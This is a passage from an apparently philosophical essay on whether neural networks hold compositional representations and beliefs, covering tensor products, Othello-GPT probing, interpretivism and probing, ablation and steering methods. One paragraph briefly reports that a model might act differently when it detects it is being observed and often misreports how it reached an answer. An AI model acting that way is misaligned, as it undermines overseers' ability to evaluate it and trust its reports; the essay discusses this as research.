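| Mary loves John | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

Adding the two people's vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences. With roles, the two states differ.

To find the lover in the first state, we split the state into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiply each pair by the lover vector entry by entry, and add the products within each pair. The first pair gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. The result, (2, 4), is twice John's vector, because the lover vector multiplied by itself in this way gives 2. The same steps with the beloved vector give 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2, and (6, 2) is twice Mary's vector. In the second state, these steps give Mary as the lover and John as the beloved.

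The roles here are at right angles. If they were more alike, say (1, 0) for lover and (0.6, 0.8) for beloved, the same method would return John plus 0.6 of Mary. Smolensky proves that one can still recover each filler exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, by multiplying by a corrected vector. For the lover, this is (1, −0.75), which cancels the beloved role. Two-dimensional role vectors can keep only two roles apart this way. If a network uses more roles than its dimensions allow, the recovered fillers start to mix. With random role vectors, the interference becomes as strong as the right answer once the number of role-filler pairs reaches a limit that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

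Smolensky denies that this merely implements a classical system. He thinks symbols often usefully describe what such a network represents, but he expects the network to process the whole state at once, by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, rather than apply rules one at a time. He says a network that only imitated a symbolic program would be just as brittle as the program. Guarini defends him on this point in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*.

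Reading back a filler takes only weighted sums, so a linear probe could detect from these states whether John is the lover. But it could work equally well on a network with a separate, unstructured feature for John-as-lover. Only comparing the probes for different sentences would distinguish the two networks, since in Smolensky's network the probes for John-as-lover and John-as-beloved share a part.

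### Compressed sentences

Van Gelder made a more general reply, which Aydede discusses at length in *Language of Thought*. A written sentence contains its words. Van Gelder calls this concatenative composition and argues that there are other kinds. A representation is *functionally* compositional if general and reliable procedures can build it from its constituents and recover them from it, whether or not it contains them.

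Gödel numbering, which codes formulas as numbers, is an example. If loving is 1, Mary is 2 and John is 3, and these codes are used in word order as powers of the first three primes, "John loves Mary" becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600 and "Mary loves John" becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500. Factorising either number recovers the words, but no digit of 600 is the code for John, loving or Mary.

A process might need to unpack this hidden structure before using it. If so, the processing would depend entirely on the unpacked sentence, and the system would be classical in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. In 1990, Chalmers built a pair of networks to test whether unpacking is necessary. He used five names and five verbs, which make 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael", each with a passive counterpart.

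1. The first network learned to squeeze the words of a sentence into a short vector and to restore the words from the vector. It packed longer sentences in stages, treating the code for a phrase as if it were another word.
2. The second network learned to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive. It received only the compressed vectors, never the words.
3. Chalmers then used the first network to unpack the result and check it.

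After training on 75 of the pairs, the second network produced the correct passive for all 50 others. In a harder version, the compressing network had also learned from only some of the sentences, and about 65% of the new passives were correct.

This is good evidence that a network can respond to structure without unpacking it. It is weaker evidence of systematicity, because there were so few names that the training sentences almost certainly included each one as both subject and object. A person who has only heard "Zelda loves John" can immediately understand "John loves Zelda", and the experiment did not test for that ability.

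### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) repeat the original dilemma in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a reply to Smolensky that first appeared in 1990. They stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. Tensor products fail this condition. In the state (4, −2, 3, 1), the first unit's activity is 4. John contributed 1 and Mary 3, but the unit holds only the sum. As Aydede reports, Fodor and McLaughlin grant that such states have constituents in an extended sense but insist that a constituent that isn't there can't cause anything. The network's processes therefore can't respond to it, though a classical explanation of systematicity requires them to.

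That inference seems too quick. Two notes played together produce only one air pressure at each instant, but a string tuned to one of the notes will still vibrate in response to it. Similarly, subtracting John ⊗ lover from the state and adding Bill ⊗ lover changes the decoded lover to Bill and leaves the decoded beloved as Mary. Nanda and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT worked the same way, by adding a direction to a sum that also represented the rest of the board. If replacing a summand changes one predictable thing, it is hard to dismiss that summand as causally idle.

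Fodor and McLaughlin also made an argument about what an explanation of systematicity has to achieve. According to Hadley, it rests on a principle of nomological necessity, which says that systematicity should follow from a mind's architecture as a matter of law. Being able to build a systematic network isn't enough if one can build an unsystematic one just as easily from the same materials. Hadley replies that the relevant necessity holds for some networks as much as for classical systems. That seems fair if the comparison is between particular systems. A network that can represent love only in Smolensky's way can't represent John loving Mary without also being able to represent Mary loving John, but a programmer can write a classical program that can represent the first and not the second.

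Aydede questions what either side would gain by winning. Fodor and McLaughlin had not shown that processes can respond to structure only when the constituents are explicitly present, and he thought nobody yet knew whether this was true. But he argues that if networks like Smolensky's and Chalmers's do respond to structure, they have a language of thought, because the original arguments for that hypothesis did not concern whether symbols sit side by side. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* reaches the related conclusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but the supposed counterexamples do not refute their conclusion. By 1994 there were at least half a dozen such models, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports no major classicist who had conceded in print.

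If propositional structure requires only parts that recur and join in a definite way, Aydede is right that tensor products have it, even though someone inspecting the units one by one would see nothing like a sentence. In that case, tensor products can't serve as examples of facts represented without propositional structure, and anyone who thinks networks represent facts that way needs a different kind of network as an example.

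### A network trained on sixteen propositions

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon described a small network they had trained to classify sixteen propositions about animals, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). The network had sixteen input units for the coded proposition, four hidden units, and one output unit for true or false. It learned all sixteen propositions and also gave sensible answers to new ones, classifying "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

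They then asked where in the network the belief that dogs have fur was located. On the common-sense view, they argued, beliefs are *propositionally modular*, meaning that each is a distinct state with its own content, a person can gain or lose each one more or less separately, and each can cause behaviour by itself. Suppose Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. On this view, she could go there only because of the emails, without her belief about her assistant playing any part.

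Nothing in the network seemed to correspond to this. Every weight helped produce the answers to many propositions, and no unit or group of weights was specific to the proposition that dogs have fur. It therefore made little sense to ask which stored proposition had caused the network to answer "true". The researchers also trained a second network on the same propositions and one more, that fish have eggs. Its weights differed throughout from those of the first, and the researchers could find no feature shared by the two networks that could be called the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that *if* human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind common sense describes.

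Andy Clark and others replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon should have looked at the activity of the hidden units rather than at the weights. Weights that look jumbled can produce orderly patterns of activity, and networks with different weights can group their inputs in the same way. Such a pattern could play the role of a discrete belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already answered a similar objection by arguing that patterns of activity come and go, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep or thinking of something else.

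Modern probing strengthens Clark's reply, mainly because it comes with interventions. The small network processed one proposition at a time, so it never had two active contents to separate. Othello-GPT carries information about 64 squares at once, and researchers can edit one square and see what happens to the rest. As with Alice, they can also ask which of several contents was responsible for an output. Li and colleagues' disc-by-disc edits are a reasonable test of this, and they picked out mostly the discs that made the network's top move legal.

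Chawla and colleagues matched the probe directions for their ordinary and scrambled games using only a rotation. Two networks can therefore share a way of organising the board that comparing individual weights or directions would not reveal.

The separation is imperfect. Baldwin's edit to A1 also changed B2, and removing one pawn from Karvonen's chess network made the others harder to read. A defender of common sense can accept some of this, since changing one of a person's beliefs often disturbs others. The worry about lasting beliefs is harder to answer, because the network represents the board in its activity only while it is processing a game. For facts stored in a network's weights, the nearest evidence comes from edits like the one that made a network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which worked in only one direction. Probing therefore gives good reason to think that a network can have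 modular states while it is running, but much less reason to think that its long-term memory is modular.

### Maps

A representation can also have parts without being like a sentence. A town map is accurate if the church and the pub are where it shows them, and inaccurate otherwise. Its symbols can recur and change places, so anyone who can draw the church north of the pub can also draw the pub north of the church. Elisabeth Camp argues in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that this makes thinking with maps systematic, as thinking in sentences is. If so, systematicity is evidence for recombinable parts but not specifically for sentence-like structure.

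A map differs from a sentence in how its parts combine. In "the church is north of the pub", the words "north of" stand for the relation. On a map, the positions of the church and pub symbols show the relation, and no separate symbol stands for it. A practical advantage is that someone who adds a school to the map also shows its distance and direction from every other building, while someone who adds a sentence about the school to a list would have to infer those facts or write them down separately.

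The same feature limits what a map can express. An ordinary map has no predicates and no symbol for "not". An empty spot may mean that there is no church there or that nobody has surveyed it. The map also has no quantifier, so it can show a pub in each of twelve villages but can't express that every village has one. It can't show that the church is in one of two places while leaving open which one, and it can't place the church north of the pub without also showing how far north. Mapmakers can add conventions for some of these, such as a question mark or a crossed-out symbol, but each addition makes the map a little more like a language.

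Chalmers's generalized propositional attitudes cover both maps and sentences, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting what a system can do. A system that has only maps can misrepresent where a village's church is, but it can't represent the question of whether every village has one.

### Is the Othello board a map or a list?

Probes on Othello-GPT decode a state for each of the board's 64 squares. The result can be interpreted as a map of the board or as a list of 64 propositions. Both have the same content, because a full board and a full list rule out the same possibilities. Successful edits to the model's board state are also compatible with both interpretations, because later layers could compute the legal moves from either a list of discs or a layout.

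Geometry is a better test of whether the network uses a list or something like a map. The network never receives the board's layout, so any sign of the layout inside it was learned. The directions for "mine" on different squares could be entirely unrelated in a list, but in a map one would expect them to reflect the layout. They might have one component for the row and another for the column, so that a single operation could shift every disc one column to the right. One might also expect mistakes to fall on neighbouring squares. Baldwin's edit did spill over from A1 to its diagonal neighbour, but that is a single case, and Baldwin could not rule out that the probe was responsible.

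A code with row and column components would also be a tensor product, with "mine" as the filler and the square as the role. So evidence of a map could also be evidence of the recombinable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. The alternative, which has no such parts, is a list of 192 unrelated features. Researchers who train a separate probe for each square can't distinguish these designs unless they compare the probes' directions.

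As another test, researchers could train a network on games in which one move is hidden and the remaining moves show that the missing disc is on either C4 or E6. A map could shade both squares to show that each is half likely to hold the disc, but the shading would not show that exactly one of them does, which something more like a sentence could. The researchers could then edit the network's state so that it represents C4 as occupied. If the network then represented E6 as empty without further edits or evidence, it would have represented the connection between the two squares as well as its uncertainty about each. The researchers would still have to rule out that it kept two complete maps, one for each possibility.

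A similar uncertainty, about which rules apply, already arises in Chawla and colleagues' network for two versions of Othello. The network splits probability nearly evenly between the two games' moves, which would not be expected if it represented a single definite board, in either format. It could represent two boards, or one board and an estimate of which rules apply.

In ordinary Othello, the moves determine the state of every square, so a network need not represent that a disc is on one of two squares or that its location is unknown. Text often gives only this kind of partial information. Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes on language models' activity to distinguish false propositions from unknown ones. A blank spot on a map doesn't make this distinction, because it could mean that nothing is there or that the area is unexplored. The probes' success suggests that the models' activity carries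 more information than an ordinary map could, although a map with its unexplored regions marked could carry this much.

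## The view that behaviour, not probing, settles what a system believes

People who disagree about whether Othello-GPT contains a map or a list agree that one has to look inside the network to find out. Interpretivists instead hold that to believe something is to be best interpreted as believing it, given how one acts. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes a fuller definition from Chalmers, on which a system believes that p if interpreting it as believing p makes sense of its behaviour and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of cases.

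Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus. The answer is an objective fact about what is inside them, and an observer can make educated guesses about it. For an interpretivist, it is more like asking whether they have style or talent. Looking for a network's beliefs with a probe might be a mistake, like looking for a person's style with a brain scanner.

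### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. Suppose the speaker says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is rational and has broadly intelligible beliefs. The speaker then probably believes that it is raining, and the words probably mean that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the interpreter then tests this guess on other occasions and in other sentences.

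Dennett is more interested in prediction. We can predict what a pot on a stove will do from the laws of nature, and what an alarm clock will do from its design. With a good chess computer, treating the machine as a rational agent is more practical. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He thinks a system has beliefs, in the only sense that matters, if we can usefully predict its behaviour in this way.

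Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more information. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and how those facts depend on one another. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could discover his beliefs in practice. Of the six principles he proposes, two matter most here. Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence, and his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

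On Davidson's version of this view, probes provide no direct evidence of belief. They might help an interpreter guess what a system will say, but only what it says would count as evidence. The same goes for Dennett, who writes that when two interpretations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, "no other evidence counts" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Lewis's version leaves limited room for probes. His interpreter knows everything about Karl's brain, but the 1974 principles use this knowledge mainly to establish how Karl behaves and what evidence he has had. Internal states matter more in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983), where the interpreter needs a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states. The scheme has to work for Karl at different times, for others of his kind, and in circumstances that never arose. Lewis compares this to a pocket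 calculator. A hardware state counts as having 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A faulty calculator in the same state has the same number in its register, even if the state doesn't have its usual effects there.

Probes and edits are a good way to look for such a scheme in a network. A probe can find a state that varies with the disc on E4 over thousands of games, and edits can show what that state normally does. On Lewis's later version, the network could then represent a disc on E4 even on a rare occasion when the state had no effect on its predictions. Behaviour still has priority in one respect, because a scheme is correct only if it makes the best overall sense of what systems of that kind do.

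### What Friedman and Duede think probes miss

Friedman and Duede would rather study what language models do than decide whether the models have beliefs, so they aren't strict interpretivists. But an interpretivist could share their criticism of probing. Researchers typically list the functions of a belief, look for an internal state that performs them, and conclude that the state is a belief. Friedman and Duede think this method fails to rule out other explanations.

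Their main example is acceptance, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a climber might believe that a rope is sound but, before a dangerous descent, accept that it isn't. Acceptances guide behaviour, occur in many domains and have to be fairly coherent, so an acceptance could pass many of the tests for belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances change with the practical stakes. To tell which state the climber is in, one has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the climber does. When a probe is trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false", its training data include neither kind of variation.

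In another example, researchers traced how Claude plans a rhyming couplet and found that a rhyme word it had not settled on still influenced the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that Claude's plan lacked the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose ways of carrying out plan A that keep plan B available. The same internal finding can therefore count for or against an intention, depending on which human behaviour one compares it with.

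They borrow a case from neuroscience to show how behaviour can guide the search for mechanisms. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They then watched fish catch prey and learned that prey produce much narrower signals, and that the wide ones are mainly communication between fish. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

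For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training or standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose single-use or reusable utensils. Without examining any activations, the researchers found that the models' stated views often changed after they had debated the issue or read about it, and that their choices changed too.

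The point about acceptance seems right as a criticism of probes trained only on truth labels, but it is a weaker reason to prefer behaviour to internal evidence, because researchers can record activations while they vary the stakes. If the state for *the rope is sound* disappeared when only the length of the drop changed, that would suggest acceptance rather than belief. Behaviour can also mislead. Friedman and Duede mention that a model might act differently when it detects that it is being observed, and that models often misreport how they reached an answer. They don't want researchers to abandon work on mechanisms, but they deny that it is the largest part of the explanation.

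### Two boards for one network

More behavioural tests might not be enough either. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, takes up an old worry of Quine's and Davidson's. It argues that rival sets of attitudes could fit the same behaviour and internal organisation, leaving no single correct thought log. This would be a problem for safety, since whether an agent is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find stricter constraints on interpretation.

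Othello-GPT provides an example of such a tie. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps each square with its mirror image, such as C5 with E3, but leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged. One interpreter takes the token written "C5" to name C5, and takes a direction in the residual stream to mean *the player to move has a disc on C5*. A rival takes the same token to name E3 and the same direction to mean *the player to move has a disc on E3*, and does likewise for every other square.

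The rival interpretation takes the opening C5, C4, D3 to be its mirror image, E3, D3, C4, which is equally legal and flips the mirror images of the same discs. Every prediction the network makes fits both interpretations, as does every probe score and every edit. The training data can't settle which is correct, because in random play each game is as likely as its mirror image, and the network never sees a board.

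Davidson gave a similar example, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He thought such alternatives were as harmless as having both Fahrenheit and Celsius. That seems right for the two boards as well. An interpreter can choose either and stick to it, and if the network represents an abstract board, the two interpretations may not even differ in content.

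Some rival interpretations of a system's behaviour matter more than others. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a standard treatment. It may believe that the treatment works and want to tell the truth, or it may believe that experts *say* the treatment works and want to repeat what they say. A probe for truth may fail to separate these two propositions, and the recommendation fits both interpretations. But researchers can show the chatbot strong evidence that the experts are wrong, and it should respond differently under each interpretation.

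Lewis would probably expect most serious ties to break in a similar way. He accepts that interpretation is sometimes indeterminate because no interpretation fits perfectly, and suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refuses to accept that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. Proof that they could would only convince him "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, and it is hard to see it as an argument. He later added the constraint that interpreters should prefer natural properties, such as being green, to contrived ones, such as being green until a certain date and blue afterwards. This doesn't help with the two boards, since neither is more natural than the other.

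When schemes remain tied for best, Lewis suggests counting only what they agree on. A thought log could follow the same rule. For Othello-GPT, it could record that the player to move has discs on two neighbouring squares without specifying which ones.

### Lookup tables and robot vacuum cleaners

The philosopher Ned Block raised a well-known objection involving systems that behave alike in every situation. A machine could have a table of every possible list of Othello moves, with the legal next moves beside each list. It would find the right row and copy out the answer. It would never make a mistake, but it seems to have no beliefs about discs. An interpretivist who considers only behaviour has to attribute the same beliefs to this machine as to any network that gives the same answers.

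One reply is that there are far too many games for anybody to build such a table, so any real system that copes with so many new positions must be doing something cleverer. Li and colleagues found behavioural evidence of this when a network handled an opening that they had removed from its training data. The reply makes behaviour a good guide to belief, but it doesn't show that belief consists in behaviour. The table's shortcoming is internal. Its rows are separate, so no single state records the colour of the disc on E4 for all the rows in which it matters, and there is nothing one could edit to flip that disc. Lewis's later version can treat this difference as relevant, but Davidson's can't.

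DeVita objects more broadly that interpretivism attributes mental states too freely. Under the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue counts as knowing how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner counts as wanting to clean the flat, although Deep Blue may only be processing data about positions. DeVita also argues that words such as "belief" imply the psychology and brain states of living things, and would replace them with neutral terms such as "B-state", in which a system answers a query from its stored information and attaches a degree of certainty.

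An interpretivist can fairly reply that the complaint about brain states assumes that beliefs need a particular kind of inner cause, which is the point in dispute. The vacuum cleaner is a harder case, because attributing wants to it helps predict what it will do. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a "unity condition" that would exclude the simplest systems. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so saying that it wants food identifies a pattern we would otherwise miss. A thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one simple mechanism explains every time it closes the switch. But applying the condition requires some knowledge of the mechanism, so an interpretivist who adopts it no longer relies on behaviour alone.

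### Does Othello-GPT believe anything about discs?

Othello-GPT's only behaviour is to assign probabilities to next moves. One interpreter could say that it has beliefs about where the discs are and uses the rules to work out which moves are legal. Another could say it has beliefs only about which moves may follow which lists of moves. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour, because the list of moves determines the board and the board determines the legal moves. The interpretation with discs is much more compact, which is a good reason to use it. But if only behaviour counts, the discs could be just a device the interpreter uses to keep track of which moves are legal.

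Near the end of a game, behaviour also gives little evidence of what the network believes about most of the discs. Suppose H8 is the only empty square. Whether a player can move there depends only on the 21 squares that share a row, column or diagonal with it. The colours of the other 42 discs don't affect any prediction the network has left to make. An interpretivist could still attribute beliefs about those colours to the network, as the simplest extension of the beliefs that explained its earlier predictions. Researchers can use a probe to check whether the network has kept track of them.

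If the edits count as evidence, they favour the view that the network has beliefs about discs over the view that it has beliefs only about moves. They worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, and there would be no reason to expect this if the network had beliefs only about which moves may follow which lists. Lewis's interpreter can use this result, because the physical facts include how the network would behave if its states were different. Davidson's interpreter would have to treat an edited network as the same subject behaving normally, and it is much less obvious that this is justified.

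Chalmers raises the same question about language models, asking whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He calls this tricky, but thinks the models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language. That seems right for Othello-GPT too, and it fits the two mirror-image boards, which have the same structure.

It is less clear that the network *believes* what it represents. A person who knows where the discs are can use that knowledge to win, to let a child win or to catch a cheat. A network trained on random games uses the board only to predict legal moves. It also has no practical stakes, and Friedman and Duede's test depends on varying them, so researchers can't use the test to tell whether the network believes that there is a disc on E4 or merely accepts it.

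## Whether networks use what probes decode

A network can carry information that has no effect on what it does. If beliefs guide behaviour, that information can't give the network a belief. Edits matter to the dispute about belief because they can test whether the information has an effect.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in 2021 that probes can easily decode information a network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, they trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but kept a grammatical property, such as tense, the same in every training example, so that it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still decode the property from the trained networks, largely because the word vectors the networks started with already reflected it. Probes even did better than chance on a property that the researchers had added to the data at random.

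### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes a test for each of the three conditions on representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The tests concern whether the activations at a given layer represent a property Z. She divides the network at that layer. The part before it turns an input into an activation vector h, and the part after it turns h into an output.

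A successful probe is the test for whether a network contains information, but part of the probe's score may come from what it learned from its own labels. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) isolate the network's contribution without editing anything. They trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it the grid before and after each program but not in between. They then trained some probes to decode the intermediate grids using the real meanings of the commands, and others using invented meanings that are at least as easy to decode. If the probes do better with the real meanings, the model must have contributed something, because it learned only from programs that used them. They found evidence that it had. Their method can't show whether the model uses the grids when it writes programs.

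Harding's test for use requires an edit, a, with two effects:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g for Z

g′(a(h)) ≈ g′(h) for every plausible probe g′ for any other property

H is the entropy of the probe's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. The edit should therefore make Z harder to decode and leave everything else unchanged. If the network then performs worse, it was using the information about Z.

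Harding mentions every plausible probe because nobody knows how the rest of the network reads h. An edit that confuses one probe might leave the information intact in the form the network reads. She therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network, and counts a probe as plausible only if it is accurate and does nothing the rest of the network couldn't. In practice, researchers can check only a sample of probes and properties, so Harding accepts that representation is a matter of degree.

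Researchers test for misrepresentation by starting from a model's mistake and trying to correct it. Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, an edit that makes the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and changes nothing else, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

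*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the third condition, the possibility of misrepresentation, is unnecessary because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Other researchers question the second condition. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes information that a system uses from information that is merely in a usable format. If a usable format were enough, a successful linear probe might be enough evidence of representation. But the paper also expresses doubt that information counts as represented if no other part of the system has access to it, because it would then play no role in explaining behaviour. That doubt seems right here, because a claim about what a network represents is supposed to help explain what the network does.

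### The three conditions for one square

In the earlier example, Black opens with C5 and White can then play C4, C6 or E6. The disc on D4 is black, so for White it is "theirs".

The information condition is easy to meet, since linear probes with these labels are almost always right. To test for use, researchers would edit the network's activations so that the probes no longer clearly favour "mine" or "theirs" for D4, without changing their outputs for the other squares or for whose turn it is. C4 is legal only because D4 is black, so it should lose probability. B6, D6 and F6 would be legal if D4 were white, so they should gain some. C6 and E6 are legal either way and should remain among the most probable moves. If the network's predictions instead became less certain for every move, the edit might have damaged the network.

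The edits researchers have made to Othello-GPT replace "theirs" with "mine" rather than with uncertainty, and the network's predictions then mostly fit the new board. This is better evidence of use than a drop in performance, because many kinds of damage make predictions worse but few make them right for a different board. There is weaker evidence that the edits change nothing else. Baldwin's edit to A1 also changed B2, and the usual error measure would detect such a side effect only if the second square affected which moves were legal.

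Othello-GPT gives some probability to illegal moves, especially late in the game. To test whether misrepresentation causes these mistakes, researchers could look for positions where the probes decode the wrong state for D4 and the network favours a move that would be legal only if D4 were in that state. Correcting D4 should then make the move less likely. The main edits instead changed correct board states to incorrect ones. They show that a false state can cause errors in the rest of the network, but not that false states explain the network's own mistakes. The possibility of such errors is arguably enough for Harding, who requires only that misrepresentation be possible.

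### Removing a direction

Harding's edits are ideals, and researchers use several methods to approximate them. One is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It deletes the direction that a linear probe has found:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In the earlier example of a layer with two units, cats produced (3, 1) and (5, 3), other pictures produced (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the probe's weights were (1, −1). For the first cat, w · h and w · w are both 2, so the formula subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (2, 2). The second cat becomes (4, 4), and the other pictures do not change. The cats now have the same values as the other pictures, so anything the network did by telling them apart in this layer should fail.

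Network layers often carry the same information along several directions. Researchers therefore delete the first probe's direction, train a new probe on what is left, delete that probe's direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing. For comparison, they delete an equal number of random directions.

If deleting the probe's directions harms the network's performance much more than the random deletions do, its performance depended on something in those directions, but not necessarily on the property the probe was meant to find. If a probe for cats has learned to detect indoor scenes instead, deleting its direction removes information about indoor scenes. The comparison with random deletions would probably not reveal this, because a random direction is unlikely to carry such useful information. Harding adds that directions for different properties overlap, and must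 overlap if there are more properties than dimensions. Removing information about one word's part of speech can therefore disturb the network's information about another word.

If nothing happens after the deletion, the network may be ignoring the property, but it may also have another copy. Nonlinear probes can sometimes still decode a property after researchers have removed everything that linear probes can find. The earlier network that was given two pictures is an extreme case. No linear probe could decode whether the pictures matched, so amnesic probing would find nothing to delete, however much the network relied on the match. Later layers may also undo the edit, as they did when Li and colleagues edited a disc at only one layer. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) partly addresses the problem of extra copies by training a probe while switching off random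 parts of the activations. The probe then has to learn more than one way of reading the property, so an edit based on it is more likely to reach every copy.

Despite these problems, amnesic probing experiments in 2021 showed that removing a highly decodable property, such as a word's part of speech, doesn't always have a major effect on a model's performance, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on the property the probe decodes.

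In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without deleting anything. They calculate how sensitive a model's prediction error is to small changes in its activations, and what share of this sensitivity lies along a concept's directions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and a concept occupies ten of them. Ten random directions would account for 1% of the sensitivity on average. If the concept's directions account for 4%, the score is log₂(4/1) = 2. The researchers then subtract the score for a control probe trained on random labels.

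They applied this measure to 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two language models. The decodability of most concepts rose and then levelled off. For several of them, including part of speech, the sensitivity score peaked early and then fell, though it stayed above zero. A concept can therefore remain easy to decode while the model's predictions become relatively less sensitive to it. Sensitivity is only a rough guide to whether the model uses a concept, because a direction might affect predictions for reasons unrelated to the concept.

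### Swapping activations between inputs

Deleting a property from a network's activations can leave activations that the network would never produce by itself. To avoid this, researchers can run the network on two inputs that differ in the property, copy activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes to match the first input. Li, Nye and Andreas did this when they made a language model treat two beakers as empty.

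The two inputs should differ only in the property being tested, which is hard to arrange outside simple cases. In Othello it is impossible, since two games that leave different discs on D4 must also differ in their moves. Harding also points out that a swap gives the network its state from a different input, and that state may have been wrong. Swaps are therefore not well suited to explaining a network's mistakes.

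The location of a swap also affects what it can show. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) studies how models judge whether reasoning is valid. When the researchers copied activations from an invalid answer into GPT-oss-20B, the model's verdict often flipped, including at the layers where probes for validity were accurate. This is good evidence that the model uses something in those layers. But the verdict also flipped often at the earliest layers, where a swap is almost the same as replacing the words. Near the output, the activations may already contain the answer, so a swap there may copy the model's decision without showing how the model made it.

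Swapping activations can also mislead when it has no effect. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a tiny two-layer transformer processes a short rationale and then makes a claim about a hidden state. The researchers copied the activations for one rationale into a run on another, and in all 64 pairs the claim followed the actual input rather than the copied activations. The activations at those positions therefore had no influence after the swap. However, the network may have used the rationale earlier, since the position that produces the claim can attend directly to the rationale's tokens in the first layer.

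The clearest example of the difference between decoding and use comes from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which examines transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. Probing alone would therefore have suggested the wrong layer for the counting mechanism. Perhaps the middle layers carry information used to compute the count rather than the count itself.

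### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did to turn an opponent's disc into "mine". A positive result can be very specific, because researchers can predict how the output should change, not just that it should get worse.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compares two ways of finding a direction. The researchers trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then used the probes' directions to make Llama-2 models treat false statements about Spanish words as true, and vice versa. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model treated an edited false statement as true with the same confidence as a real true one.

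| Source of the direction | False to true (13B) | True to false (13B) | False to true (70B) | True to false (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression is a standard way to train a linear probe. The other method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the smaller model, the logistic regression direction had little effect, and someone who tried only that direction might have concluded that the model didn't use the information. A direction can sort examples well without being the one along which the model's own activations move. A steering edit can also fail because it is too small or applied at the wrong layer, or because the network uses several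 directions together.

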